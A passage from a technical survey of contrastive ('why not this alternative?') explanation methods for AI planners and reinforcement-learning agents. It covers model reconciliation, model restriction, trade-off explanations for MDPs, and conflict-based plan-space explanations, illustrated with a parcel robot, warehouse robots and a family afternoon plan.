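Running a full planner for every set would be slow, so Valmeekam and colleagues propose a faster test. It uses a family of estimates called hᵐ, which give a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal by considering at most *m* propositions together. When *m* is 1, the test ignores delete effects, so anything that becomes true stays true. Even this crude test rules out the parcel robot's stairs, because "the stairs are open" is false at the start and no action makes it true. The search begins with *m* = 1 and moves to a larger *m* only if no set of corrections gives an infinite estimate.

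The approximation is sound, meaning that every explanation it finds refutes the foil. An hᵐ estimate never exceeds the true cost, so if the estimate is infinite, no plan exists. The approximation is also complete, meaning that it will find an explanation if there is one, because hᵐ equals the true cost once *m* is large enough.

But the explanation may not be the smallest. Suppose a robot has one single-use pass, and the foil has it ride a lift and then go through a gate, both of which require the pass. The correction that riding the lift uses up the pass is enough to refute the foil. Two other corrections together also refute it, namely that the gate also needs a code and that the front desk, where the user expects the robot to get one, doesn't issue codes. With *m* = 1, the search doesn't account for the loss of the pass but detects that the robot will never have a code, so it returns the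 pair. With *m* = 2, it would have found the single correction.

### The fire chief's foil

In Valmeekam and colleagues' firefighting example, the chief is planning how to put out a small fire. The system's plan includes sending small engines and addressing the media. The chief would also like to send big engines and post on social media, and so enters a foil with four actions, in this order:

- deploy small engines
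- deploy big engines
- post on social media
- address the media

The foil contains two conflicts, both caused by delete effects missing from the chief's model. Deploying the small engines deletes the proposition "no engines deployed", a precondition for deploying the big ones. Posting on social media deletes a precondition for addressing the media, since reporters will pick up the news from the post.

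The system's answer mentions only the social media conflict. A plan that satisfies the foil must contain all four actions, so one conflict is enough to rule out the foil. The chief still believes that both kinds of engine can go out together, and will discover the other conflict only by asking about a foil that includes both.

Pointing out the engine conflict would have refuted the foil just as briefly, and a fire chief might care more about engines than about a media statement. Counting corrections gives no reason to prefer either answer. In principle, a designer using Chakraborti and colleagues' search can weight corrections differently, but someone would then have to decide which facts matter most to the user.

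RADAR-X took 51 seconds to compute this answer on a machine with an Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. Valmeekam and colleagues consider such times practical for mission planning, where people take time over the final decision anyway. But the figure comes from a single foil, and a chief who then asked about the engines would have to wait for a second search.

### Impossible foils and costlier ones

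RADAR-X searches for corrections only when the foil is impossible, as with the stairs in the parcel case. Taking the lift is possible because the robot can fetch the card first, so no true correction could make that foil impossible.

When a foil is possible but has a higher plan cost, RADAR-X reports the difference. The user can then insist on the foil or ask for a model reconciliation explanation. For the lift, RADAR-X would report that it takes 3 minutes longer than the hallway, but not that the card is the reason for the extra time.

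RADAR-X's explanations focus on impossibility because Valmeekam and colleagues chose to let the chief keep a costlier plan. RADAR-X can also suggest revised plans that keep part of the foil.

An answer can also blur this distinction. If the parcel robot's user didn't know that the robot could fetch a card, telling them that the lift needs one would make the lift seem impossible. They would drop the foil, which satisfies the definition of a contrastive explanation, even though they might have been happy to wait the extra 3 minutes.

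### Users whose model is unknown or too coarse

All of these methods need the user's model as an input, but people's models are not in a form that a planner can read. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a system would have to learn the model, but assumed for their paper that it was available. Later work has tried to use less information about it.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a method called HELM, first published in 2018, for users whose model of the task is simpler than the agent's. HELM treats the user's model as an abstraction of the agent's model, with some propositions deleted from the initial state, the goal and every precondition and effect. Deleting conditions can only make the task easier, so any plan that works in the agent's model also works in the abstraction. The user can therefore accept that the agent's plan is possible, but still needs an explanation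 of why the foil isn't.

The possible abstractions form a lattice, a structure that orders models by how much detail they leave out. The agent's full model is at the bottom, and the top may be an empty model in which every plan seems possible. The method uses the foil to work out where in the lattice the user's model might be, since the foil must be possible in that model. It then looks for the smallest set of propositions that would make the foil fail once the user took them into account.

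Suppose the parcel robot's user may be overlooking "the robot has the access card", "the stairs are open", or both. The lattice then has four models. If the user asks "why not the stairs?", their model must lack "the stairs are open", which leaves two candidates, one with the card proposition and one without. The robot can't tell which is right, but adding "the stairs are open" refutes the foil in either model, because taking the stairs requires them to be open and they are not.

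If the system underestimates what the user knows, its answer may include something they already know, but it will still refute the foil. The same search works when the user has false beliefs rather than missing ones. Such a user might also think the agent's plan is impossible, so Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting people ask separately about any step they doubt. A coarse model can even help someone who knows every fact but hasn't worked out the consequences, because it contains only the details needed to see why the foil fails.

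HELM, as described here, deals with impossible foils. If a system instead needs to show that its plan is optimal, and is unsure about some of the user's beliefs, it can look for corrections that would work whatever the user believes. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue robot that is unsure about four points in its commander's model, which leaves sixteen possible models. The robot only has to build two models, one with every uncertain point set to make the task as easy as possible and one with every point set to make it as hard as possible. If its plan is optimal in the easy model, where rival plans are strongest, and can be carried out in the hard one, the plan is optimal in all sixteen.

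The resulting explanation may include facts that the commander already knows. The robot can avoid some of this redundancy by first asking what the commander knows. For example, if the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed, the plan may need no explanation.

Another approach is to infer the user's mistake from the question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model checks four things in turn:

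1. Does the robot's database include that kind of object?
2. Can the robot in fact perform the action now?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the scene?
4. Is a missing precondition blocking the action?

The check that resolves the question also provides the explanation. The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot will change its own model. The original search does not allow this because it only changes the user's model to bring it closer to the agent's.

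In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, the system correctly explained every case of a missing object and 79% of the cases of an unmet precondition. The 79% comes from only eleven situations, each run three times. The system answers only questions about why the robot can't do something, and Besch and colleagues leave the question of why one plan is better than another to future work.

### Names the user would recognise

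Telling a user that "the lift needs a card" works only if "lift" and "card" mean the same to the user as they do in the planning model. Planning models often contain names their programmers chose for convenience. Besch and colleagues' robot, for instance, stored a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after an IKEA product, and the language model sometimes interpreted this as an IKEA bag. When they added a short dictionary of such terms to the prompts, accuracy on unmet preconditions rose from 79% to 92%.

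A dictionary helps when the agent's model has a symbol for everything that matters but some of the names are odd. It helps less with systems that learn their own internal representations, which may have no equivalent in ordinary language. Sreedharan and colleagues point to methods in which the system learns to translate explanations from those representations into a vocabulary agreed with the user, though this translation can introduce errors of its own.

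### What the designer wanted

The building manager might have put the card reader on the lift so that the robot, and anyone walking with it, would pass an advertising screen in the hallway. "The lift needs a card" would still be the smallest correct answer to "why not the lift?", but it would leave out why the lift needs a card.

Caglar and colleagues argue that explanations like this can mislead people by directing their attention to the agent and away from its designer. Their method adds a second part to the explanation. It starts from a hypothesis about the designer's goal and a list of the facts in the initial state that the designer could have influenced, then looks for three sets of changes to the user's model:

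- corrections that make the robot's plan optimal, as in ordinary model reconciliation
- further corrections, if necessary, after which every optimal plan also achieves the designer's goal
- hypothetical changes to facts under the designer's control, after which at least one optimal plan does not achieve that goal

The algorithm minimizes the total number of changes across all three sets. The hypothetical changes may not exist, for example if the designer's goal would have come about without any intervention. Because designers may want to hide their influence, Caglar and colleagues expect the explanations to come from a separate system working for the user. That system would need a hypothesis about the designer's goal, which the method doesn't supply.

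On the five benchmark domains, the average time per problem ranged from 8 to 76 seconds, compared with less than half a second for an ordinary complete explanation. The designer's goals were randomly chosen facts that the robot's plan made true, so the tests measured speed rather than the ability to uncover real motives.

Caglar and colleagues also ran a study with 120 people recruited online, who helped robots reach a flag by choosing between routes. In one scenario, the shortest route went through a gap too narrow for the robot, another route passed several ads, and a third had no ads. The robot recommended the route with the ads. Participants received a fixed payment, so every ad they sat through lowered their hourly pay.

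A third of the participants got no explanation. Another third got an explanation of the robot's choice, such as that the robot was too wide for the gap. The rest also learned that the designer wanted the robot to pass the ads, and had turned it to face left and placed boxes to narrow the gap.

Learning the designer's aim increased trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average trust in the designer was 0.65 with no explanation, 0.71 with the robot's explanation and 0.77 when they also learned the designer's aim. Their trust in the robot also rose, from 0.74 to 0.76 and 0.81, though the last increase was only marginally significant. Yet the participants who knew the designer's aim were the least likely to avoid the ads. With only two routes, they chose the ad-free one 18% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had only the robot's explanation. With a third route that the robot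 could not complete, the figures were 9% and 35%.

Some participants seem to have taken the designer's goal as an instruction. One wrote that choosing another route might mean "failing the brief", and another wasn't sure whether the task was to avoid the ads or to see them. Caglar and colleagues suggest that losing a few seconds to each ad wasn't enough to make people put their own interests first, and propose paying participants for speed in future experiments.

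## Answering a foil by working out the alternative

Model reconciliation answers "why not the lift?" with facts that the user lacks, so it needs some estimate of what the user believes. Another method, which Krarup and colleagues call model restriction, doesn't need that estimate. The system plans again with the lift made compulsory and shows the new plan beside the old one.

### From question to hypothetical plan

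The method has four steps:

1. The user asks a contrastive question about the plan, such as "why the hallway rather than the lift?"
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint φ, a condition that any given plan either meets or fails. For the parcel robot, φ is "the robot rides the lift".
3. The system adds φ to the planning model Π. The result, written Π × φ, is the hypothetical model.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model. Its solution is the hypothetical plan, which the system checks against the original model before displaying it.

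Every plan for Π × φ must also be a plan for Π that satisfies φ. A restriction can therefore only rule plans out, so the robot can't satisfy the user by riding the lift without a card. It has to fetch the card first, so the answer to the user is that the hypothetical plan takes 9 minutes, compared with 6 for the hallway.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a vehicle that took road A. If the trip would have been longer without road A, saving time explains the choice.

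The lift comparison helps both the user who had never heard of the card and the one who hadn't added up the minutes, so the system doesn't have to work out which of them is asking. However, users must find the reason themselves. That is easy with two actions, but two long plans can differ in dozens of places, most of them unimportant.

### Writing the foil into the model

Krarup and colleagues express their constraints in PDDL2.1, a standard language for describing planning tasks whose actions take time. They cover seven forms of question, drawn from a study of what people ask about plans. Three of these show how the technique works.

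If the user asks why the plan leaves out action *a*, the constraint has to force *a* into the plan. The system creates a proposition, has_done_*a*, which is false at the start. It gives *a* an extra effect that makes the proposition true and adds the proposition to the goal, so any plan that reaches the goal must include *a*.

If the user asks why the plan includes *a*, the system instead forbids *a*. The proposition not_done_*a* is true at the start and the goal requires it to be true at the end, but *a* deletes it and nothing restores it. Any plan that uses *a* therefore fails.

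If the user asks why the agent took *a* rather than *b* at a certain point, the system follows the original plan up to that point and applies *b* instead. The resulting state becomes the initial state of a new planning problem. If another robot is still carrying out an action, the system schedules the remaining effects for the time when the action would have finished. The hypothetical plan consists of the original actions up to that point, then *b*, then the actions the planner finds for the new problem.

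Krarup and colleagues illustrate these constraints in a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, must deliver two pallets among six shelves arranged in a ring. The two robots can't be in the same place. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone can unload a pallet there, and it can't do so while carrying a pallet. The original plan takes 20.0 minutes. Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

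| Question | Constraint | Hypothetical plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | Tom must load it | 23.5 minutes |
| Why does Tom move on to shelf 2? | Tom must not make that move | 23.5 minutes |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 rather than load pallet 2? | Tom loads it at that point | None exists |

The hypothetical plan for the second question shows that Tom moves to shelf 2 so that Jerry can reach shelf 1. The move seems unnecessary, since Tom has finished his work and nobody needs him at shelf 2. But if he stays at shelf 1, he blocks Jerry's way, so Tom has to go back and deliver pallet 2 himself. The first question leads to the same hypothetical plan.

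With the third foil, both robots end up holding pallets before anyone has set up a shelf. Neither can put its pallet down, and neither can set up a shelf while carrying one.

### Obeying the letter of the foil

A planner may satisfy a constraint in a way that misses the point of the question. When asked why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, which no delivery needs, the planner had him set it up and then carry on as before, in a plan that took 23.0 minutes.

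Krarup and colleagues therefore devised a stricter constraint, which tracks every fact that depends on the forced action and requires at least one goal to depend on such a fact. Under this constraint, the planner produced a 29.0-minute plan in which Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picked it up again. Ruling out such detours would probably require a further search through groups of redundant actions. Krarup and colleagues also doubt that every forced action should have to serve a goal, because some users only want to know whether the plan has room for an extra errand.

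Questions about order have a similar loophole. When asked why Jerry delivered pallet 1 before pallet 2 rather than after it, the system produced a plan in which Tom delivered pallet 1. This plan met the constraint on the order of Jerry's deliveries because Jerry no longer made both. A user who wanted Jerry to make both would have to add that as another constraint.

### How long the answer takes

Answering each question takes one run of the planner, whereas searching through corrections to the user's model may take many. But a constraint can make planning harder, so Krarup and colleagues measured the effect. They generated 840 random questions, ten of each of the seven types for each of twelve benchmark problems about space station crews, freight depots and lifts.

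For each problem, the median increase in the time to find a first plan was below 4 seconds. Both extremes came from one depot problem that originally took 245 seconds. Forbidding an action added 117 seconds, while replacing one saved almost all of the 245. Replacement questions tend to be quick to answer because they fix the start of the plan and leave less to work out.

The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within its time limit, which was three minutes for most problems and six for the hard depot problem. It failed most often on questions that forbade an action (30 of 120), possibly because some of those actions were essential.

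### Asking again

The user can put a new question to the original model or to any hypothetical model produced so far. Constraints then accumulate:

Π × φₓ = ((Π × φ₁) × φ₂) … × φₙ.

The combined constraint φₓ gives the same result as the whole series, but few users could have stated it at the start. In the parcel example, a user who has seen the 9-minute plan might ask why the robot can't ride the lift without fetching the card. The model now requires the robot to ride the lift and forbids it from fetching the card, and no plan satisfies both constraints. This tells the user that the robot must fetch the card to ride the lift, which the first comparison left the user to work out.

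With enough constraints, a user can single out any valid plan, if necessary by replacing one action at a time. To test whether a planner could handle constraints accumulating in this way, Krarup and colleagues applied up to twelve random questions in sequence to each of 30 problems, with five minutes of planning time per question. The planner still found a plan for 20 of the problems after all twelve questions. Only three problems had failed by the fifth question, and people in a later user study asked roughly five questions. When a problem became too hard, the cause was usually a single constraint rather than the combined effect of many.

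### When the foil turns out better

Sometimes the hypothetical plan is better than the original. Since it is also valid in the original model, the user can adopt it. Hypothetical plans were often better on Krarup and colleagues' harder problems, even though a program had generated the questions at random. In the best case, a replacement question led to a plan with a duration about 85 shorter than the original's 256.

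An added constraint can help a planner with limited time find a better plan. Such a planner explores only some of the possibilities, and the constraint can close off a part of the search where the planner was getting stuck. An optimal planner could never gain from a constraint, because every plan it might find afterwards was already available.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* exploits this by repeating the same question. It adapts model restriction to eight types of question about systems that change continuously, such as a car that must travel at least 30 units of distance and stop within 50 units of time. The first plan took 32 units of time. The system then repeatedly applied the question "Why isn't the plan shorter?", each time requiring the planner to beat its last result. The duration fell to 31.5, then 18, and after nine such questions to 10.95. The planner found nothing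 better because the shortest possible trip takes 2√30, or about 10.95, when the car's acceleration is limited to 1 in either direction.

Another example from the same work shows why the check against the original model matters. The original plan speeds up for one unit of time, coasts for thirty and then brakes. When asked why the car didn't accelerate again instead of coasting, the system returned a plan that took only 12 units. But its hypothetical model had dropped the acceleration limit for the substituted action, so the car in the original model could not have followed that plan. The correct answer was that the car was already accelerating as hard as it could.

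A good foil can also expose a mistake in the planning model. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to expose such mistakes in planning for teams of robots. A solution in this system specifies which robot does which task, when, and by what route. The user's foil changes the task assignments, for example by giving a task to a dump truck instead of an ambulance, and the planner works out a new schedule and new routes.

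If the new assignment is impossible, CE-MRS reports why: the robot lacks a required capability, a task would start before one that must come before it, or no route exists. Otherwise, it compares the two schedules, discards differences of less than about 10%, and describes the rest in sentences.

In one example, using the dump truck lengthens the mission from 46 to 63 minutes, and the explanation gives the truck's speed as 4 metres per second and the ambulance's as 40. The robots' speeds contain an error, which an operator who knows the vehicles may notice. Schneider and colleagues treat the system's plan as optimal only for the problem as entered.

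### Trade-offs between policies

A plan relies on actions having predictable effects. When they don't, researchers often use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action can lead to several states, each with a known probability. The solution is a policy, whose cost is an average over all possible outcomes.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, consider a robot that crosses a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. These aims conflict, so the planner combines them into a single scalarised cost:

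C(π) = k₁V₁(π) + k₂V₂(π) + … + kₙVₙ(π).

Vᵢ(π) is the rescaled expected value of one attribute, such as travel time, under policy π. The weight kᵢ represents how much that attribute matters.

When a user asks "Why this policy?", every other policy is an implicit foil, and there are too many to discuss. Sukkerd and colleagues reduce them to at most one per attribute. For each attribute that the chosen policy could improve on, their system looks for a Pareto-optimal policy that does better by at least a set amount. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy can beat it on one attribute without doing worse on another. To find one, the system solves the original problem with a cap on that attribute. Standard methods for capped problems can return policies that choose actions at random, which are hard to describe, so the system uses a form of optimization that allows only one action per state.

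If the required improvement is too small, the alternative may be almost identical to the chosen policy and reveal little. If it is too large, there may be no policy that achieves it, so the system can treat the improvement as a target and penalize any shortfall. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest that in a conversation, the system could take the amount from the user's question.

The explanation then states what the alternative would gain, what it would lose, and that the gain did not justify the loss under the robot's priorities. For example, another route might be 5 minutes shorter but add 0.4 to the expected number of collisions. If nothing else differs, rejecting that route means that the robot treats one collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes of travel (5 ÷ 0.4). A user who considers a collision only as bad as 2 minutes of travel can then tell that the robot has the wrong priorities.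 Sukkerd and colleagues found that the explanations helped people make this kind of judgement.

### Policies that an agent has learned

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent often has no planning model that a system could add a constraint to, but the system can still simulate what would happen if the agent behaved differently.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed this idea on a small grid. The agent must get from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, rather than right until it reaches a wall and then up.

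The agent has learned a value Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. To build a policy for the foil, the system adds a bonus for the actions that the user mentioned:

Q_foil(*s*, *a*) = Q_learned(*s*, *a*) + Q_bonus(*s*, *a*).

The bonus is meant to be just large enough to make those actions preferable to the learned ones. It shrinks with distance *d* from the current state, in proportion to exp(−(*d*/σ)²), so the agent follows the suggestion nearby and returns to its usual behaviour further away. The designer sets σ to control how far the foil extends. The agent can still depart from the suggestion if doing so brings more reward in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this more realistic than forcing every move.

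The system then simulates both policies using a model of how actions change the state. It can learn this model if nobody supplies one. Raw coordinates and rewards would mean little to a user, so trained classifiers translate them into descriptions such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap". The explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other. In a pilot survey of 82 people, respondents tended to prefer explanations of whole policies to explanations of single actions.

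The answer can depend on how long the agent follows the foil. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl in which the agent takes one or more actions suggested by the user and then returns to its own policy. If the parcel robot took one step towards the lift and then resumed its policy, it might turn round and use the hallway. The comparison would then show the effect of a short detour, which isn't what the user asked about.

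Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let users describe longer-lasting foils in ordinary language. Their system explains a trained controller that runs two pumps to keep the water in a set of tanks at the right level. Language models interpret the question and choose among three kinds of alternative:

- A different action, such as another pump voltage, held for a stated period.
- A different manner, such as "more conservative". The system adjusts the controller's actions by the rule *a*′ₜ = *a*′ₜ₋₁ + α(*a*ₜ − *a*′ₜ₋₁), where *a* is the original action and *a*′ the new one. If the controller would raise a voltage from 4 to 8, α = 0.5 raises it only to 6, while an "aggressive" α = 1.5 raises it to 10.
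- A different policy, such as a simple on-off switch. One language model writes the code for it, another checks that the code does what the user asked, and a third helps to fix errors.

The system simulates the alternative and compares the resulting water levels and rewards. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. Kim and colleagues use language models to explain a separate controller's decisions, not the models' own. Extending the approach to a language-model agent would require a safe way to try the action the agent didn't take, such as on a copy of the website or files it was working on.

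*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) answers "why not?" by naming the condition under which the robot would have chosen the foil, without showing what the foil would lead to. In one example, a caregiver asks why a robot ended a memory exercise rather than repeating the sequence. The robot replies that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below it would have repeated the sequence. The parcel robot's equivalent would be "if I already had the card, I would have taken the lift". This gives the reason directly, but it doesn't tell a user who still wants the lift how long it would take.

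*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead searches for alternative actions that would have produced a better outcome, without needing a user to suggest a foil. When the user already knows another policy well, an explanation can list only the states where the agent departs from that policy, an approach that *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) formalizes.

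### What one hypothetical plan can prove

"Ride the lift" covers many plans, and the hypothetical plan is only one of them. If it is better than the original, one example is enough to show that the original wasn't the best available. If it is worse, the comparison shows only that one way of following the foil is worse. To reject the foil altogether, the system would need to know that

C(π) ≤ C(π′) for every plan π′ of Π × φ,

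where π is the original plan. A planner that stops at the first valid plan it finds doesn't establish this.

Suppose the planner overlooks a spare card hanging one minute from the lift. Using the lift would take 5 minutes, but the system reports 9, and the user abandons a better idea because of the explanation.

If the planner has proved that the hallway plan is optimal, no foil can beat it, but the system may still overstate the difference. With a spare card 3 minutes away, the lift would take 7 minutes, which is one minute longer than the hallway rather than the reported three. Someone with a reason to avoid the hallway might well accept one extra minute but not three.

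The car's first plan of 32 units shows this risk. In one of Krarup and colleagues' crew-scheduling problems, a single replacement question added 2,541 to a plan duration of 2,880. The foil may really require that much more time, or the planner may have searched poorly, and nobody can tell which without an optimal plan for comparison. Replacement questions put the foil at a particular disadvantage because they keep the start of the original plan, which the planner designed for a different continuation. Forcing one action and forbidding the other avoids this because the planner can then rearrange the whole plan.

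A lower bound on how long a plan must take would settle some cases without an optimal planner. If a quick estimate, like those RADAR-X uses, showed that no plan with a lift ride could take less than 7 minutes, the 6-minute hallway plan would be faster than every lift plan, including any the planner hadn't found.

Simulating a policy can also hide unlikely outcomes. The simplest version of Van der Waa and colleagues' method follows only the most probable sequence of events, so a route with a 10% chance of ending in a trap could look safe. They note that a system could represent the range of possible outcomes instead, but this would make the explanation more complicated.

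Failure to find a plan is also ambiguous, because the foil may be impossible or the planner may have run out of time. To help distinguish the two, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* proposes loosening every condition in the model by a small amount δ, which can only make the goal easier to reach. A verification program then checks whether any sequence of up to *k* steps reaches the goal. If none does, none does in the original model either. This proof doesn't rule out longer plans or tell the user what makes the foil impossible.

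## Answering a foil by naming the goals it rules out

A hypothetical plan shows only one way of following the foil. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, proposed telling the user what all plans that follow the foil have in common. Suppose the parcel is due in 8 minutes. The lift takes 9, so every plan that uses it is late. The answer to "why not the lift?" is then "because the parcel wouldn't arrive in time".

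Eifler and colleagues developed the method for oversubscription planning, where the agent cannot achieve everything the user wants. Such a task has hard goals, which every plan must achieve, and soft goals, which the user might give up. It can also limit a plan's total cost. Eifler and colleagues attach no values to the soft goals, because they assume users find it hard to state their preferences in advance. The explanations are meant to help users work out what they want.

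### Conflicts and corrections

A plan property is a statement that is true or false of a given plan, such as "the parcel arrives within 8 minutes" or "the robot uses the lift". A marker can turn the second into a goal, as in model restriction. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues later added properties about order, such as "deliver the parcel before the letter". A partial foil can therefore become one or more soft goals.

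One property entails another in plan space if every plan that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. If Π is the set of all plans that achieve the hard goals within the cost limit, then *p* entails *q* when

{π ∈ Π : π satisfies *p*} ⊆ {π ∈ Π : π satisfies *q*}.

Using a lift makes a robot late because of this building and this card reader, not as a matter of logic. In one of Eifler and colleagues' examples, a truck with 13 units of fuel has three packages to deliver, and delivering the first rules out delivering both of the others. With 16 units, that entailment no longer holds.

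A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although each smaller subset has a plan that achieves it. "Use the lift" and "arrive in time" form a conflict because the robot can do either but not both. "Take the stairs" is a conflict by itself because the stairs are closed.

Each conflict contains the answers to several questions. If a user asks why a plan leaves out some of the goals in a conflict, the answer is that achieving them would mean giving up at least one of the others. The three deliveries form a single conflict, so the answer to "why not the first package?" is "because then you can't deliver both of the others", and the answer to "why not the first two?" is "because then you can't deliver the third".

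A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal in it removed unnecessarily. Suppose the parcel robot's user also wants it to avoid the hallway, where a meeting is going on. There are now three soft goals, with these conflicts and corrections:

- **Conflicts:** {use the lift, arrive in time} and {avoid the hallway, arrive in time}
- **Corrections:** {arrive in time} and {use the lift, avoid the hallway}

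The user can either accept a late parcel or give up both goals about the route. The second correction contains two goals, but it is minimal because restoring either one would bring back a conflict.

The conflicts determine the corrections, and vice versa. Removing some goals makes the rest achievable exactly when at least one goal is removed from each conflict, so the corrections are the minimal sets that include a goal from every conflict, known as minimal hitting sets. Conversely, if a set of goals shares none with some correction, its goals can all be achieved together after that correction. An unsolvable set must therefore share a goal with every correction, and the minimal sets that do so are the conflicts.

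### Why the answer covers every plan

If using the lift conflicts with being on time, every plan that uses the lift is late, so the user doesn't have to wonder whether the planner chose a poor example of the foil. With a spare card next to the lift, as in the earlier example, the two goals would not conflict, and a correct solver would not report that they did.

This guarantee requires more work from the planner. Finding one plan is enough to show that a set of goals is achievable, but to show that it isn't, the planner has to rule out every plan. The guarantee also holds only within the planning model, which may be out of date.

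The answer also omits how far the plan would fall short of a goal. A user who reads "The parcel wouldn't arrive in time" doesn't learn that it would be only one minute late, which might be acceptable. A designer can add goals with other thresholds, such as "arrive within 10 minutes", but must choose them beforehand.

Eifler and colleagues find the conflicts by testing sets of goals with a planner, starting either with all the soft goals and removing them one by one, or with none and adding them. In the worst case, the number of planner runs grows exponentially with the number of goals. The later method of Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues explores the possible states once and records the largest sets of goals it achieves. It then adds one more goal to these sets in every possible way and keeps the smallest results, which are the conflicts. With the tightest cost limit tested, this method solved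 1,189 of 1,517 benchmark problems, compared with 1,026 for the best earlier version.

A faster search can't help if the list of conflicts is itself enormous. Suppose any *k* of *n* goals are achievable together, but never *k* + 1. Every set of *k* + 1 goals is then a conflict, so the number of conflicts is

*n*! / ((*k* + 1)! (*n* − *k* − 1)!).

In a version of the card game Freecell that Eifler and colleagues used, the planner could meet its goals for any two of the four suits but not for three. That gives four conflicts, one for each set of three suits. With 20 goals, of which any ten but no eleven could be achieved together, there would be 167,960 conflicts.

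In practice, the list of conflicts is often short. With the tightest cost limit, the average was below ten conflicts in more than half of the 45 benchmark domains, though one problem had 3,060. A system can also reduce the work by answering only the question asked, making the foil compulsory and looking for conflicts among the remaining goals. For Freecell, Eifler and colleagues suggest replacing the list with a single sentence, "It is only possible to finish two card suits", but they leave finding such summaries automatically to future work.

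### Reading answers off the two lists

Fouilhé and colleagues use conflicts and corrections to answer a wider range of questions, which they collected by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. In their running example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match in one afternoon. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}. Dropping either goal resolves it, so there are two corrections, {cooking} and {match}.

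If the current plan includes shopping and the match, the parent might ask about cooking in four ways:

| Question | What the system looks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why am I not cooking? | Conflicts between cooking and goals the plan achieves | Because you would miss the match |
| What if I cook? | The same conflicts | You would miss the match |
| Can I cook? | Whether there is any such conflict | No |
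| How can I cook? | Corrections that keep cooking | Drop the match |

To state the rules exactly, let Q be the goals in the question, T the goals that the current plan achieves and N the goals that it doesn't. For "why not", "what if" and "can", the system computes

min {C \ Q : C is a conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ Q}.

For "how", it computes

min {R \ N : R is a correction and R ∩ Q = ∅}.

Here, "min" discards any set that contains another set in the collection. In the example, Q is {cooking}, and removing it from the conflict leaves {match}. For "how", the correction {cooking} does not help because it gives up what the parent wants, so again only {match} remains.

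The condition C ⊆ T ∪ Q leaves out conflicts that involve goals the plan doesn't achieve anyway. If cooking, shopping and a piano lesson conflicted only when all three were included, and the plan had no piano lesson, that conflict would not rule out adding cooking.

If the first formula yields no sets at all, the plan can accommodate the foil without losing any goals. If it yields the empty set, the goals in the question conflict with each other. That would happen if the plan included only shopping and the parent asked, "Why not cook and go to the match?"

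The "no" in the table means "not without giving something up". Fouilhé and colleagues chose this meaning because the human planners who gave sample answers never considered dropping a goal the plan already achieved. A parent who is happy to miss the match needs to ask "how" instead.

If the parent makes all three goals compulsory, there is no plan. The system then answers "Why is there no plan?" with the list of conflicts and "How can I make it possible?" with the list of corrections. Any one conflict explains the failure, but the parent may resolve it and still face others, whereas a single correction is enough to act on. Fouilhé and colleagues used a larger version of the afternoon, with 19 goals, in a user study. It had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, too many to read out.

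### A solver between two translators

In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, a language model handles the conversation and a solver computes the conflicts. A question goes through up to four steps:

1. A question translator identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. "Do I have the time to buy shoes?" becomes a "can" question about shopping.
2. If the user mentions a new goal, a goal translator writes it as a logical formula. "Never bring the kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not".
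3. The solver, which is built on an existing planner called Fast Downward, computes the conflicts and corrections.
4. An explanation translator selects from them, summarizes them and writes the reply.

The translators and the component that suggests questions are separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with different instructions. The explanation translator receives both lists, even when the question needs only one. If a user asks "why not?" and then "so how could I?", it can answer the second question without calling the solver again.

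This division means that "you can't do both" is based on the solver's search through the possible plans. The solver guarantees only the lists, so a translation error before or after it runs can still mislead the user. If the system misunderstands the question, it may correctly answer a different one, so the interface shows the user its interpretation. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the errors, the system asked for unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up.

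The replies are harder to check. The explanation translator is instructed to rely only on the lists it receives, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries were accurate. They also did not test the goal translator, which they switched off during their user study so that every participant would face the same problem.

### The foil as a clue to what the user wants

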